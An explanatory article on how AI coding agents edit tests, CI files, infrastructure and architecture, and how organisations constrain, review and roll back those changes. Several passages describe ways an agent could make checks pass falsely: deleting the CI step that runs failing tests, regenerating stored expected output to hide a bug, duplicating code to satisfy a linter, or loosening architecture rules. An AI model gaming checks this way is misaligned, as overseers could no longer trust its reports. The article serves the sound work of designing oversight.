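# AI agents that change software tests, architecture and infrastructure: how organisations adapt, and how changes are overseen and undone

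## How software changes reach users, and what makes up an agent's operating environment

An AI coding agent is an AI model that carries out a programming task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a text editor or a cloud account. While earlier programming assistants finished the line a person was typing, an agent takes a whole request, reads the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests and hands over a finished proposal. At some companies, agents now write most of the code. They also write tests for it, files that configure the servers it runs on and, sometimes, instructions for later agents.

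Software companies have long put changes through a fixed series of steps, with checks meant to catch mistakes before they reach customers. Most of those checks are also files, often stored in the same folders as the product, so an agent with permission to edit the product can often edit the checks too. How much that matters, and what a company should keep out of the agent's reach or make reversible, depends on the details of the process.

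### From an edit to a customer

Suppose an online shop wants to add a box for delivery notes to its order form. The shop keeps its code in a repository, which stores files and their full history, and customers get whatever is on the main branch. A person or an agent creates a separate branch for the change, where edits affect nobody else. Even this small change requires a text box on the page, server code that accepts the text, and a new database column to store it.

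The rule at this stage in GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook*, the code-hosting company's handbook for its own teams, is never to give an agent a task without a failing test. For the shop, the test could submit an order with a note and then look for the note in the database. It fails at first because the column does not exist, and the agent works until the test passes.

The new form should run somewhere before customers see it. Production is the live system, with real users and data, and test systems are copies for trying things out. *Environments*, a guide from the web hosting company Vercel, distinguishes production from preview and from local development on the programmer's own machine. By default, pushing new work to a side branch creates a preview deployment, a running copy with its own web address where a colleague can type into the new box. Whether such a copy is harmless depends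 on the passwords and connections it holds. Vercel warns that a version built with production settings can reach production services and data even before anyone releases it to customers.

When the box works, the author opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that the hosting platform holds for checks and review before anyone merges it into the main branch. This starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every proposed change according to a configuration file in the repository. Large projects often use test selection, running only the tests that the change could affect. Most also have some flaky tests, which sometimes fail even when nothing is wrong with the change. Independent tests, which the author of the change did not write and cannot alter, are the most useful for judging an agent. The delivery-note test is independent only if somebody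 else wrote it and the agent cannot edit it.

The change then needs approval, meaning that a named person, or a rule that a named person is responsible for, must allow it to take effect. On Vercel's default settings, a merge into the main branch starts a production deployment, and if that succeeds, the shop's public address points to the new version straight away. Unless the team has changed those settings, the merge is the last decision anyone makes before the change reaches customers. A more cautious team uses a staged release, giving the new form to a small share of customers first and widening that share only if measurements stay normal.

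After release, the team watches error rates and completed orders. In Microsoft's *DevOps Playbook for the Agentic Era* (2026), people decide whether to roll back at this stage, while agents detect anomalies, propose fixes and carry out remedies that someone approved beforehand. A rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It's an easy way to take the box off the form again, but if the new code charged some customers twice, restoring the old code doesn't return the money. The shop then needs compensation, a new action that offsets an effect that can't be undone, which in this case is a refund.

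Some changes need new infrastructure, such as servers or storage, as well as new code. To let customers attach a photo of their front door, for example, the shop would need somewhere to store the photos. Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in files, and a tool creates, alters or deletes the real ones to match, so deleting a few lines from a file can delete a database. Engineers call this practice infrastructure as code.

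*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that agents' pull requests took a median of 13.13 hours longer to merge when they changed infrastructure files, including CI configuration, as well as application code. That was 3.24 times as long, which implies roughly 19 hours for these pull requests and 6 for those that left infrastructure alone. The extra time may have been spent on careful review or waiting in a queue, which merge times alone can't distinguish.

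### How much of this work agents do

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in its October 2026 prospectus for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. It also said that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes, or state how much of the code reached production without a person's edits. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company's own use of Claude, valued at the prices its customers pay, first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding stock awards, in April 2026.

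CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens every action before it takes effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 21,000 in a month.

Vercel's figures cover a later step, deployment. On 17 June 2026 Vercel announced that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its infrastructure, up from less than 3% six months earlier, and in September it still put the share above 50%. But not every deployment reaches customers. An agent that pushes the order-form change ten times before somebody merges it accounts for ten previews and one production deployment. Vercel did not separate the two kinds, so agents' share of what customers received could be much lower.

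The visible share is smaller in public code. Amplifying (2026), which runs an index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub, in data to 1 December, and found signs of an agent on 17.8% of them. The true share is probably higher, because this figure excludes agents that leave no public sign.

### The model, the harness and the operating environment

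A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent. Software gives the model the current state of the task, checks the output for a tool request, runs the tool, returns the result, and repeats until the task looks complete. In the shop's case, the outputs might be, in turn, a request for the order page's source file, an edit to it, and a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model and the loop continues.

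The harness is the software and written guidance around a model that turn it into a working agent. *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026), commenting on a large application written entirely by OpenAI's agents, described this use of the term as two weeks old in February. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires a loop, tools, some management of what enters the model's limited context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Withholding the customer database password would meet this last, most demanding condition, but telling the agent to leave the database alone would not.

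Harnesses affect results as well as safety. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% (one task) in one harness and 12% (six tasks) in another. With numbers this small, chance may account for some of the gap.

An agent's operating environment includes its harness and everything else outside the model that determines what the agent can see and do, what it is told, and how its work is judged. It has four parts: the workspace and tools, the checks used to judge the work, the permissions and limits, and the instructions and memory carried over to later runs. The workspace is the copy of the code and running system where the agent works on one task. Copilot cloud agent, a GitHub product that works on code in the background, has all four parts, and GitHub documents them in unusual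 detail.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in a temporary development environment where it can read the code, change it and run tests. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a session lasts at most 59 minutes, and the default tools include one for controlling a web browser. Checks during the session include automatic scans for security flaws, leaked passwords and vulnerable dependencies, and the agent tries to fix any problems they find before it finishes. CI and human review come afterwards.

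Copilot works under limits that do not depend on what the model outputs. Its permissions are narrow, in keeping with the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. According to GitHub, Copilot can push to only one branch, and never directly to the main one. It has no access to other repositories or to the secrets that CI uses, and it works behind a firewall unless the customer turns it off. CI does not run on its pull requests until a person with write access approves.

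Teams give Copilot instructions in files they write. A newer feature, Copilot Memory, lets the agent store details it has worked out for itself about a repository and use them in later runs.

All of this is separate from the product, which in the shop's case is the order form and the systems behind it. A file belongs to the product if changing it alone would affect how a customer's order is handled. It belongs to the operating environment if the change would give the next agent different tools, permissions or instructions, or make it face a different check. Some files belong to both. For example, a single infrastructure file can describe both the live database, which is part of the product, and the test database, which is part of the operating environment.

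### Three files on the boundary

The file that configures CI looks like ordinary project content, and customers never see it. By the overnight test it is plainly part of the environment, since it lists the checks that every change has to pass. Edits to it are awkward because they take effect before anyone has accepted them. On a pull request, GitHub runs the CI file as it stands in the proposed change, merged with the main branch. If the agent's new form breaks an old postcode test, and the same pull request deletes the line that runs the postcode tests, CI will report success.

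Companies have several ways to close this gap. CI does not run on Copilot's pull requests until a person allows it. A team can also name owners who must review particular files. GitHub reads the list of owners from the branch that the change would merge into, so a pull request cannot change its own list of reviewers. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) released a preview of rules that let administrators control who may start CI runs and which events may trigger them, though not what the runs check. Microsoft warns that agents may stray into CI files and deployment scripts, and recommends blocking their commits to sensitive paths. The weakest protection is a written request. In its sample instructions, GitLab tells agents not to modify the CI file without checking with the team, but the same playbook has the motto "Prompts are suggestions. CI is a gate," which makes that instruction only a suggestion.

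Agents edit CI configuration files fairly often. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found CI changes in 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests from five agents, or about 7%, in data up to October 2025. (The 3.25% in the paper's abstract is a share of file changes and covers all YAML files, including those CI doesn't use.) Projects merged 67.77% of the pull requests with CI changes and 71.80% of the rest. CI runs succeeded about equally often for both groups, at 75.59% and 74.87%, and Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code. The success rates are weak evidence for this because the edited file determines what a run has to pass, so a run can succeed whether the agent repaired a broken step or removed it.

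Shared test data are harder to classify because they contain no tests. Many tests may compare the shop's output with one stored copy of known good output, which GitLab calls a golden fixture. Adding delivery notes changes the output, so those tests correctly fail and somebody has to update the stored copy. According to GitLab, projects in the Go programming language commonly have a switch that regenerates such files. If the new code also drops the tax line by mistake and the agent uses the switch, the new stored copy will lack the tax line too, and every test that relies on it will pass.

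Test data therefore belong with the checks. So does the text file in GitLab's sample guard against agents that delete tests. The guard compares the number of tests with a baseline in that file, but GitLab's version skips the comparison if the file is missing. Still, the order-form change cannot go through unless someone updates the stored output, so a complete ban on editing the environment would block legitimate work. This change needs a separate decision about the stored output, made by someone who knows that the tax line should be there.

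An instruction file is the part of an agent's operating environment furthest from running code. OpenAI (2025) describes AGENTS.md as a simple, open format for giving agents project-specific instructions and context. In practice, this means the command for running the tests, the folder layout and a list of things to leave alone. The file doesn't execute, and editing it doesn't change any customer's order, but it is part of the operating environment because later runs start from it. GitLab encourages teams to let an agent update its own instructions when it finds a better way to do something, so that the next session starts with better context. If the team keeps AGENTS.md in the repository, the edit at least appears in a pull request, alongside the text box and the database column. GitLab also suggests a second file, a running log of problems and fixes that the agent adds to as it works, and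 recommends setting the version-control system to ignore it. The log therefore never enters a pull request, and neither CI nor a reviewer will normally check what the agent has written there.

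## Workspaces and code structure built for agents

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI started an empty repository and decided that Codex, the company's coding agent, would write everything in it, including the tests, the CI configuration and the first AGENTS.md. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* that after five months the repository held roughly a million lines of code, documentation and tooling. Three engineers had steered the agents through about 1,500 merged pull requests, and the team had grown to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product, along with some outside testers.

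Those figures imply about ten merged pull requests a day, weekends included, each adding a net 670 lines or so on average. To read all of it between them, the original three engineers would each have had to read more than 2,200 lines a day. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built the product by hand for comparison. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has a vested interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

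An engineer describes a task in a prompt. Codex does the work, opens a pull request, reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, and revises the change until they approve it. People may also review it but don't have to. Few checks can block a merge, and the team often reruns a flaky test later instead of holding up the change. Agents often merge their own pull requests.

Lopopolo defends this policy by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can attend to, and concedes that it would be irresponsible in a project with few changes. Whether the policy makes sense also depends on how much harm a mistake does while it is live. A broken page is tolerable for an hour in an internal beta, but a shop that charges the wrong amount for an hour has to issue refunds, however fast its agents work.

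Progress was slow at first, and the team blamed the agents' environment rather than the model. Whenever Codex got stuck, the engineers asked what tool, rule or document was missing and had Codex build that too. Most of what follows came from this habit.

### One running copy of the application per task

Git, the version-control system, can check out several branches in separate folders, called worktrees. The OpenAI team made its application able to start from any worktree, so that each agent could run its own copy. Codex operates its copy through the Chrome browser's debugging interface. It records the page's state before and after clicking through the steps that trigger a bug, and checks for errors that occurred in between. Then it edits the code, restarts the application and repeats the steps until they run without errors.

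Each copy also has its own logs, metrics and traces (records of how long each step of handling a request took). Codex can search these with standard query languages, so it can test whether the application meets a specific speed requirement. If told to keep startup under 800 milliseconds, it can start the application, query the duration, change the code and measure again. Single runs regularly last more than six hours, often overnight.

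When the task ends, the system deletes the copy and its logs, so one agent's errors never appear in another agent's search results. But this also deletes the evidence behind the agent's verdict, unless someone saves it. Codex can preserve some of that evidence by recording one video of the bug and another of the fix.

Böckeler complains that the account lacks any verification of functionality and behaviour. That's a little harsh, since the agent does click through the interface, but the underlying worry is fair. The agent that wrote the change also chooses which buttons to press and decides whether the outcome counts as working, so this isn't an independent test by the definition used here.

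### Disposable environments for larger systems

Giving each task a full copy of the application works when the application is small enough to start repeatedly. Many companies run dozens of separate services that call one another, and copying all of them for each task gets expensive. Signadot's *Why Coding Agents Will Break Your CI/CD Pipeline* argues for a cheaper design, which the company sells. In its example, 100 agents work on a system of 50 services. A full copy for each agent would mean 5,000 running services. If the agents share one stable baseline and each adds only the service it has changed, the total is 150.

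Suppose the online shop worked this way and an agent had changed only the order service. The infrastructure starts the new order service next to the baseline. A test request enters through the ordinary web front end, usually with a label identifying the agent's task. At the order service, the routing software uses the label to send the test request to the new version, while everyone else's requests go to the old one. The baseline provides the payment, stock and email services.

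This depends on every service along the way passing the label on. If one drops it, the request goes to the old order service without warning, and the test can pass without running the new code. Work that doesn't arrive as a request, such as a nightly job that prints packing slips, needs another method. A full copy is also safer when a change affects many services at once, such as a new format for the messages they exchange.

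Databases are harder to share than services. The delivery-note change adds a column, and if the agent's order service writes to the baseline's database, the column appears for everybody. A separate database with a few invented orders avoids this, but it lacks the odd cases found in production data, such as abandoned orders and addresses in unexpected formats. A copy of production data includes those cases, but it also includes customers' real names and addresses, which someone should mask before an agent gets access. Some database systems can copy a database almost instantly by sharing all unchanged data with the original and storing only the differences, which makes it practical to give each task its own database.

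Some faults appear only in production, however good the copy used for testing is. Adding a column may take a moment on a test table with 200 rows but block orders for minutes on a production table with ten million. The courier's real system may reject a note containing an emoji that its stand-in accepts. Tests on a copy therefore can't prove that a change will work in production, and Signadot is wrong to write that an agent in such an environment has "mathematically proven" that its changes work in the wider system before it asks for human review.

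The better reply to the objection is to test for more of production's demands inside the agent's loop. *Slides for my talk on Pulling Continuous Delivery inside the agentic loop* criticises people who build applications with language models and treat production readiness as an afterthought. On this view, while agents are still building software, they should check that it and its infrastructure perform, scale, recover from failure and stay secure. The speaker admits that the first attempt at this failed. For the shop, this approach could mean filling the copied table with ten million rows before adding the column, or killing the payment service halfway through an order. Such tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to simulate, so the shop still needs a staged release and a way to roll back.

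### A short map and documents under version control

OpenAI's team first tried putting everything an agent should know into one big AGENTS.md. The file took up some of the model's limited context, which was needed for the task and the code. So many rules were marked as important that agents stopped distinguishing between them. The rules went out of date, people stopped maintaining them, and the file was hard to check for accuracy automatically.

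The replacement is an AGENTS.md of about 100 lines that serves as a table of contents for a version-controlled folder of design documents, product specifications, plans and known technical debt. Larger tasks have a written plan with a log of progress and decisions, so that a new agent can continue where an earlier one stopped. Another document grades each area of the product and tracks its weak points. The team moved as much information as it could into this folder because Codex cannot access decisions that exist only in a chat thread or in somebody's memory.

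CI checks that the documents are current, correctly structured and linked to one another. A scheduled agent also looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. These edits are recorded in version control, unlike the private log that GitLab suggests keeping out of it. However, nobody has to review the pull requests, so the edits may go unread.

### Layers, and a forbidden dependency

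Code depends on other code when it uses it, normally by importing it from another file. A system's architecture is largely the set of its parts and the rules for which may depend on which. OpenAI's team divided each area of its product into six layers. In order, and roughly described, they are Types (the shapes of the data), Config (settings), Repo (access to storage), Service (business rules), Runtime (the running process) and UI (screens). Dependencies may go in only one direction, which would normally mean that a later layer can use an earlier one but not the reverse. Functions needed throughout, such as logging in, enter through a single interface named Providers.

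As an example of the rule, suppose the shop's code is divided into these layers. An agent has built the delivery-note box in the UI layer, with a function, `checkNote`, that rejects notes longer than 200 characters. A second agent needs the same limit in the code that saves orders, so it imports `checkNote` into the Service layer. The code runs and all the tests pass, but the business rules now depend on UI code. A redesign of the order form could therefore change which orders the shop accepts, and a program without a screen, such as a bulk import, has to load the form's code to save an order.

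An automatic check can find this without understanding any of it. It lists the imports in every file, assigns each file to a layer by its folder, and looks up each pair of layers in a table of permitted dependencies. "Service uses UI" isn't in the table, so the check fails. OpenAI's team writes its own linters (programs that inspect code without running it), which lets it put repair instructions into the error messages. In the shop's case the message might read:

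```
orders/service/save.ts imports orders/ui/checkNote.ts
Service code may import only from types, config and repo.
To fix: move checkNote to orders/types/ and import it
from there in both places. Do not copy the function.
```

The text goes straight into the agent's context, and the agent moves the function and reruns the check. The last line is there because copying `checkNote` into the Service layer would also satisfy the check. The shop would then have two note-length limits, and sooner or later somebody would change only one of them.

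OpenAI's team applies the same method to naming, logging and file size. *ContextCov* (2026) derives such checks from the instruction file a project already has. In the code editor VS Code, for example, general utilities belong in one foundation folder, and an agent that tries to create a utility file elsewhere immediately gets an error. Rules about what a piece of code is responsible for can't be checked from paths or imports, so ContextCov has a language model judge the change and only issues a warning if it suspects a breach.

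Code can pass the check by conforming to the table even if the table is poorly designed. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026), a system for repairing programs under such rules, leaves the boundaries to human judgment because nobody can infer the intended design from the code alone. It can also declare a report invalid if some files belong to no component, since a clean result on only part of the code would give false confidence. At OpenAI, Codex also wrote the linters, so how independent they are depends on whether anyone examined the rules.

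Its team had the advantage of starting from nothing. Böckeler doubts that retrofitting such a harness to older, less orderly applications is always worth the effort, and compares it with running a code analyser for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts. Existing tools, among them ArchUnit and dependency-cruiser, offer a partial solution. *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation* (2026) notes that they can store a list of existing violations and then only let it shrink. If the shop starts with 340 forbidden imports, those 340 pass but a 341st fails. Once someone fixes ten of them, the list drops to 330 and those ten can't come back. This prevents new violations with very little effort, provided that an agent can't add to the list.

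### Recurring clean-up

Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including the bad ones. Engineers at OpenAI used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and could not keep up. They then wrote mechanical rules, such as preferring shared utilities to new helper functions. They also scheduled agents to look for code that breaks the rules and open small pull requests to fix it. Most of these pull requests take a person less than a minute to review and then merge automatically.

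*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes an experiment in which Codex and Claude Code, using five models, refactored codebases (improved their structure without changing what the program does) over many rounds. Complexity, code smells and estimated technical debt all fell sharply in the first round and barely changed afterwards. This suggests scheduling refactoring by how much new code has been added, rather than repeatedly refactoring the same files.

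### What drift is, and what happens to real projects

Whether such rules and clean-ups are enough depends on how fast agents' code deteriorates without them. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (Sagenschneider, 2026) cites Perry and Wolf's distinction between "erosion", which is change that violates a system's architectural principles, and "drift", which is change made without regard to them. Importing `checkNote` from the screen into the business rules is erosion, whereas copying it is drift, because it breaks no rule about dependencies but ignores how the system is organised.

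Measuring either properly requires a record of the intended architecture. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) note that no such record is available for open-source projects at scale. Researchers therefore count things that tend to accompany a decaying structure, such as complicated functions, duplicated code and circular dependencies, or they test how hard it is to make the next change.

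Two studies followed public projects on GitHub after they adopted AI tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) examined projects that began to receive pull requests from agents. It separated 401 projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that already used an AI code editor. Both studies compared the change in each adopting project with the change in matched projects over the same months, which removes the effects of general trends and fixed differences between projects.

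| Projects | Lines added per month | Analyser warnings | Complexity | Duplicated lines (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: Cursor adopters | +28.6% | +30.3% | +41.6% | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Agarwal and colleagues: agent was first AI tool | +76.6% | +17.7% | +34.9% | +7.9% (not significant) |
| Agarwal and colleagues: already used an AI editor | −6.3% (not significant) | +19.0% (not significant) | +42.9% | −0.9% (not significant) |

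Complexity rises in every row of the table, but a project that grows faster has more of nearly everything, including warnings and complicated code. When He and colleagues held codebase size constant, the effect on warnings disappeared and complexity was only about 9% higher than in comparable projects. This extra complexity remained after the speed gain ended at two months.

In the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity rose by 43% although they added no more code than before. Something other than the agents may have started this rise, because complexity was already significantly higher than in the matched projects two months before the first agent arrived.

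*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) divided 509 of these projects by whether they kept instructions for AI tools in the repository, and linked such files to a smaller loss of quality. I hesitate to credit the files themselves, because projects that had them were also far more popular and more active, and a team that writes instructions probably takes care in other ways too.

Larsen and Moghaddam looked at architecture more directly, in 74 Java projects that adopted agents and 77 that did not. They counted circular dependencies, oversized components and two other structural faults each month, up to six months after adoption. The code grew 12.8% faster than in the comparison group, while the number of faults hardly changed (+1.1%). Faults per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because there was more code with about the same number of faults. However, the confidence interval for the number of faults runs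 from about −8% to +11%, so faults may have grown almost as fast as the code.

### What happens when agents build on their own code

Experiments can hold the task fixed, which real projects can't. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, agents wrote 36 programs from scratch and then extended them in three to eight steps, without knowing what the next step would bring. The researchers measured how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a weight:

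weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

The score is the share of total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose the shop's order code has ten small functions, each with 4 paths and 25 lines. Each weighs 4 × √25 = 20, so together they weigh 200. One large function with 20 paths and 100 lines also weighs 200, so the score is 50%. An agent then adds delivery notes and gift wrapping. If it puts both in the large function, which grows to 30 paths and 144 lines, that function weighs 360 and the score rises to 64%. If it instead writes eight more small functions of the same size as the others, the total weight is still 560, but the score falls to 36%.

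Agents mostly did the squeezing. The score rose over the course of 77% of the runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-run Python projects, and it averaged 68% for agents and 34% for the human projects. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines in eight steps. The comparison with people is rough, because it sets small programs built in a handful of steps against mature projects. (Orlanski and colleagues call this score "structural erosion", which has little to do with erosion in Perry and Wolf's sense.)

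Asking for better code helped at the start but rarely afterwards. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average score improved from 49% to 21% (lower is better), but in most cases the code still got worse at about the same rate from step to step. The share of steps where GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

The experiments seem to contradict the GitHub data on duplication, but both results can be true because the researchers measured it differently. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 five-step tasks in established Python libraries. By the first step, 13.8% of runs contained a function that repeated the logic of an existing one. By the fifth step, 50.8% did, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The GitHub studies counted lines in repeated blocks. Ma and colleagues looked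 for functions that didn't call an existing function but called most of the same things it does, which can detect repeated logic even when the code is written differently.

The rise from 13.8% to 50.8% could occur without agents becoming more prone to duplication, because the measure is cumulative and counts every run that has duplicated something at least once. With a constant 13.8% chance at each step, 1 − 0.862⁵, or about 52%, of runs would contain a duplicate by step five. What the agents read and used is better evidence that they became more prone to duplication. They looked at 83.6% of the relevant library code in the first step and 35.4% in the fifth. They read nearly all of their own earlier functions throughout, but the share they reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1%.

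In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether code written by agents is harder to change later. They deleted functions from real projects, had agents write them again, and kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. They then set an agent the same follow-on task on the human version and on the agent version. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The usual measures of complexity generally didn't explain the gap, but small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained it better.

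Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come to a different conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and had agents attempt each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on their own work. In two-thirds of those cases, though, the code they inherited already failed tests for an earlier change. When the inherited code passed all of those tests, the disadvantage disappeared.

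Many of these inherited failures did not involve damage to working features. In 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change. The tests were also hidden, so the agent could not have run them. A team whose independent tests stop unfinished work from merging would avoid many of these failures. This is a reason not to copy OpenAI's light merge policy without its conditions.

The two studies still disagree about agent code that passes its tests, possibly because of the size of the programs and changes they examined. The projects in Pan and colleagues' study had a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' own patches changed a median of 17. Programs that small have little architecture to damage. Patel and colleagues found their largest gap on a benchmark with longer changes across several files in professional codebases, which is closer to OpenAI's situation.

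A framework can also determine more of the code's structure in advance. Sagenschneider had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same sixty changes to two versions of a web application, under five sets of working conditions with ten runs each. One version used Spring, a common Java framework, where a new rule usually becomes another statement in an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, where it becomes a new function connected to the rest by a configuration file. Total complexity was about the same in both versions. On most measures of where that complexity ended up, changing the agent's instructions made 2.7 to 10 times as much difference in the Spring version as in the OfficeFloor one.

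This supports OpenAI's assumption that a rigid structure holds up better than instructions, but Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor, which is a possible conflict of interest. The codebase with more of its complexity in one place did better on comprehension, cost and time, so a structure that resists drift isn't necessarily easier to work in.

### What would show that the structure holds for years

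Lopopolo says nobody at OpenAI knows how architectural coherence develops over years in a system written entirely by agents. The studies above are too short to show this. The GitHub studies estimate effects over about six months after adoption, and the experiments run for two to eight steps, except Sagenschneider's, which makes sixty changes to a single endpoint.

OpenAI could test whether its own repository is getting harder to change, because version control preserves every earlier state. People outside the team could write a set of ordinary change requests with hidden tests and give them to the same agent on the code as it stood after five months, one year, two years and three. They could then compare the success rate, the number of earlier features broken and the tokens used. The model has to stay the same, because otherwise a better model could finish the work faster every year while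 the code got worse, and the team would notice only when the improvement stopped.

Larger codebases are harder to change whoever wrote them, so the test also needs comparison projects that grew at a similar rate, some written mainly by people and some by agents without enforced layers. Larsen and Moghaddam call for longer periods of observation and for projects that used agents from the first day. The test could also check whether anyone but Codex can work in the code, using the design of *Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial of earlier AI assistants. In that trial, programmers extended a web application with or without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to new programmers, who had to develop it further without AI.

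The team would also need a dated copy of the intended architecture and a record of every later exception or rule change, because agents could keep the violation count at zero by loosening any rule that gets in their way. The same record should include the share of work spent on clean-up. If the fixed model needs more and more tokens for the same kind of change, beyond what the codebase's growth explains, while the linters still report no violations, the code is getting harder to change in ways the rules don't capture.

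## Running tests at the volume agents produce

Independent tests can keep unfinished work from merging only if CI runs them on every change, but most teams set up their CI when people wrote the changes. Danjou points out in *Your CI Pipeline Wasn't Built for This* that a team going from five pull requests a day to thirty runs the same tests six times as often, and that most of those runs reveal nothing new. Danjou runs Mergify, which sells tools for merging code and would profit from a crisis in CI.

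The number of tests is growing too. *AI coding has made CI a bottleneck*, from the project-tracking software company Linear, reports that the company's test suites almost quadrupled between January and September 2026. A team with six times the pull requests and four times the tests needs 24 times the machine time if it changes nothing else.

Agents could offset some of this by splitting their work into smaller changes, which are easier to check. But LinearB, which sells productivity metrics to engineering managers, found that its customers' pull requests were larger with AI help. The 75th-percentile pull request (larger than three-quarters of the rest) was 2.6 times as large with AI help as without it, according to Business News This Week's *LinearB launches Agentic Studio*.

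Agents also submit changes outside working hours, when CI used to catch up. Suppose the online shop's CI can check 30 changes an hour and people submit 50 an hour during an eight-hour day. By evening 160 changes are waiting, and CI clears them in a little over five hours, well before the next workday. If agents submit 50 an hour around the clock, the backlog grows by 480 changes a day.

Growth varies widely between companies. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that customers of its hosted service created 40% more CI pipelines than a year earlier and pushed code 50% more often. At Honeycomb, merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Anthropic's volume of CI jobs grew 25-fold in six months.

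### How test selection works, and what it misses

The obvious way to run fewer tests is test selection. Datadog's *Test Impact Analysis*, the manual for one commercial version, describes the usual method. The service records which code each test covers and, when a change arrives, skips every test that covers none of the changed files.

In the shop, the code that saves an order depends on the tax calculation and the note check, while the packing slip and the postcode lookup both depend on the address code. After one full run, the records look like this:

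| Test | Code files the test ran |
|---|---|
| Tax | `tax` |
| Save an order | `save`, `tax`, `checkNote` |
| Packing slip | `slip`, `address` |
| Postcode | `postcode`, `address` |

If an agent edits `checkNote`, CI runs one test of the four. An edit to `address` requires the last two.

Now suppose the postcode test also reads `regions.csv`, a list of delivery regions, and checks that the shop can quote a price for each. An agent adds a region without setting its price. The postcode test would fail if it ran, but the records list only code, so no row contains the changed file. The service selects no tests, CI reports success, and customers in the new region get an error at the checkout.

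Datadog warns about this case. Its default settings can also miss the effects of changes to library dependencies, compiler options and external services. A team can list "tracked" files, which trigger every test when they change, and mark tests as unskippable, but both measures cover only the gaps somebody has thought of. Datadog also lets the author of a risky commit request a full run in the commit message, but this helps little if the author is an agent that hasn't recognised the risk. A scheduled run of the whole suite, say once an hour, doesn't depend on anyone's foresight, although it finds the missing price only after the change has merged.

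### When the selection service falls behind

Anthropic already used test selection to reduce the load on CI when its agents' output grew rapidly. The company's *Agentic coding is straining CI*, published in September 2026, says that it patched the selection service three times before finding a sustainable solution. Galbraith (2026), in *CI is changing*, explains that the service was too slow for the new volume of jobs, so Anthropic often reran tests unnecessarily.

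That can happen because a selection service has to write as well as read. Every test run produces new records, and the service must store them before it can use them for the next change. Suppose the shop's service has a single process that writes records one at a time, which is a simple way to prevent updates from colliding, and that it can store 100 records a second. While CI produces 40 a second, each record is available almost at once. At 120 a second, the backlog grows by 72,000 records an hour, and after five hours a new record waits an hour before the service can use it.

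Late records cause different problems depending on how cautious the service is. A cautious service runs any test for which it has no recent record. This is safe but creates more jobs, which produce more records and lengthen the backlog. A less cautious service relies on old records and can skip tests it should run. Suppose an agent's merged change makes the packing slip also call `checkNote`. An hour later, the table still lists only `slip` and `address` as covered by the packing-slip test, so when another agent edits `checkNote`, CI skips that test. The unnecessary reruns that Galbraith describes are safer than skipped tests but use more compute.

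Given the growth rate alone, it is unsurprising that Anthropic needed several attempts. If growth was steady, a 25-fold rise in six months means doubling about every 39 days. A patch that doubles the service's capacity therefore lasts less than six weeks, and three such patches multiply capacity by eight, about a third of what is needed. A lasting design has to gain capacity whenever someone adds machines. For example, the shop could divide its records by test among many writers, so that no two writers ever update the same row.

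### Making each run cheaper

Linear roughly halved the machine time per test and cut the time a pull request waits for CI from more than six minutes to just over five. But it had almost four times as many tests as in January, so a run of the whole suite would still use nearly twice as much machine time.

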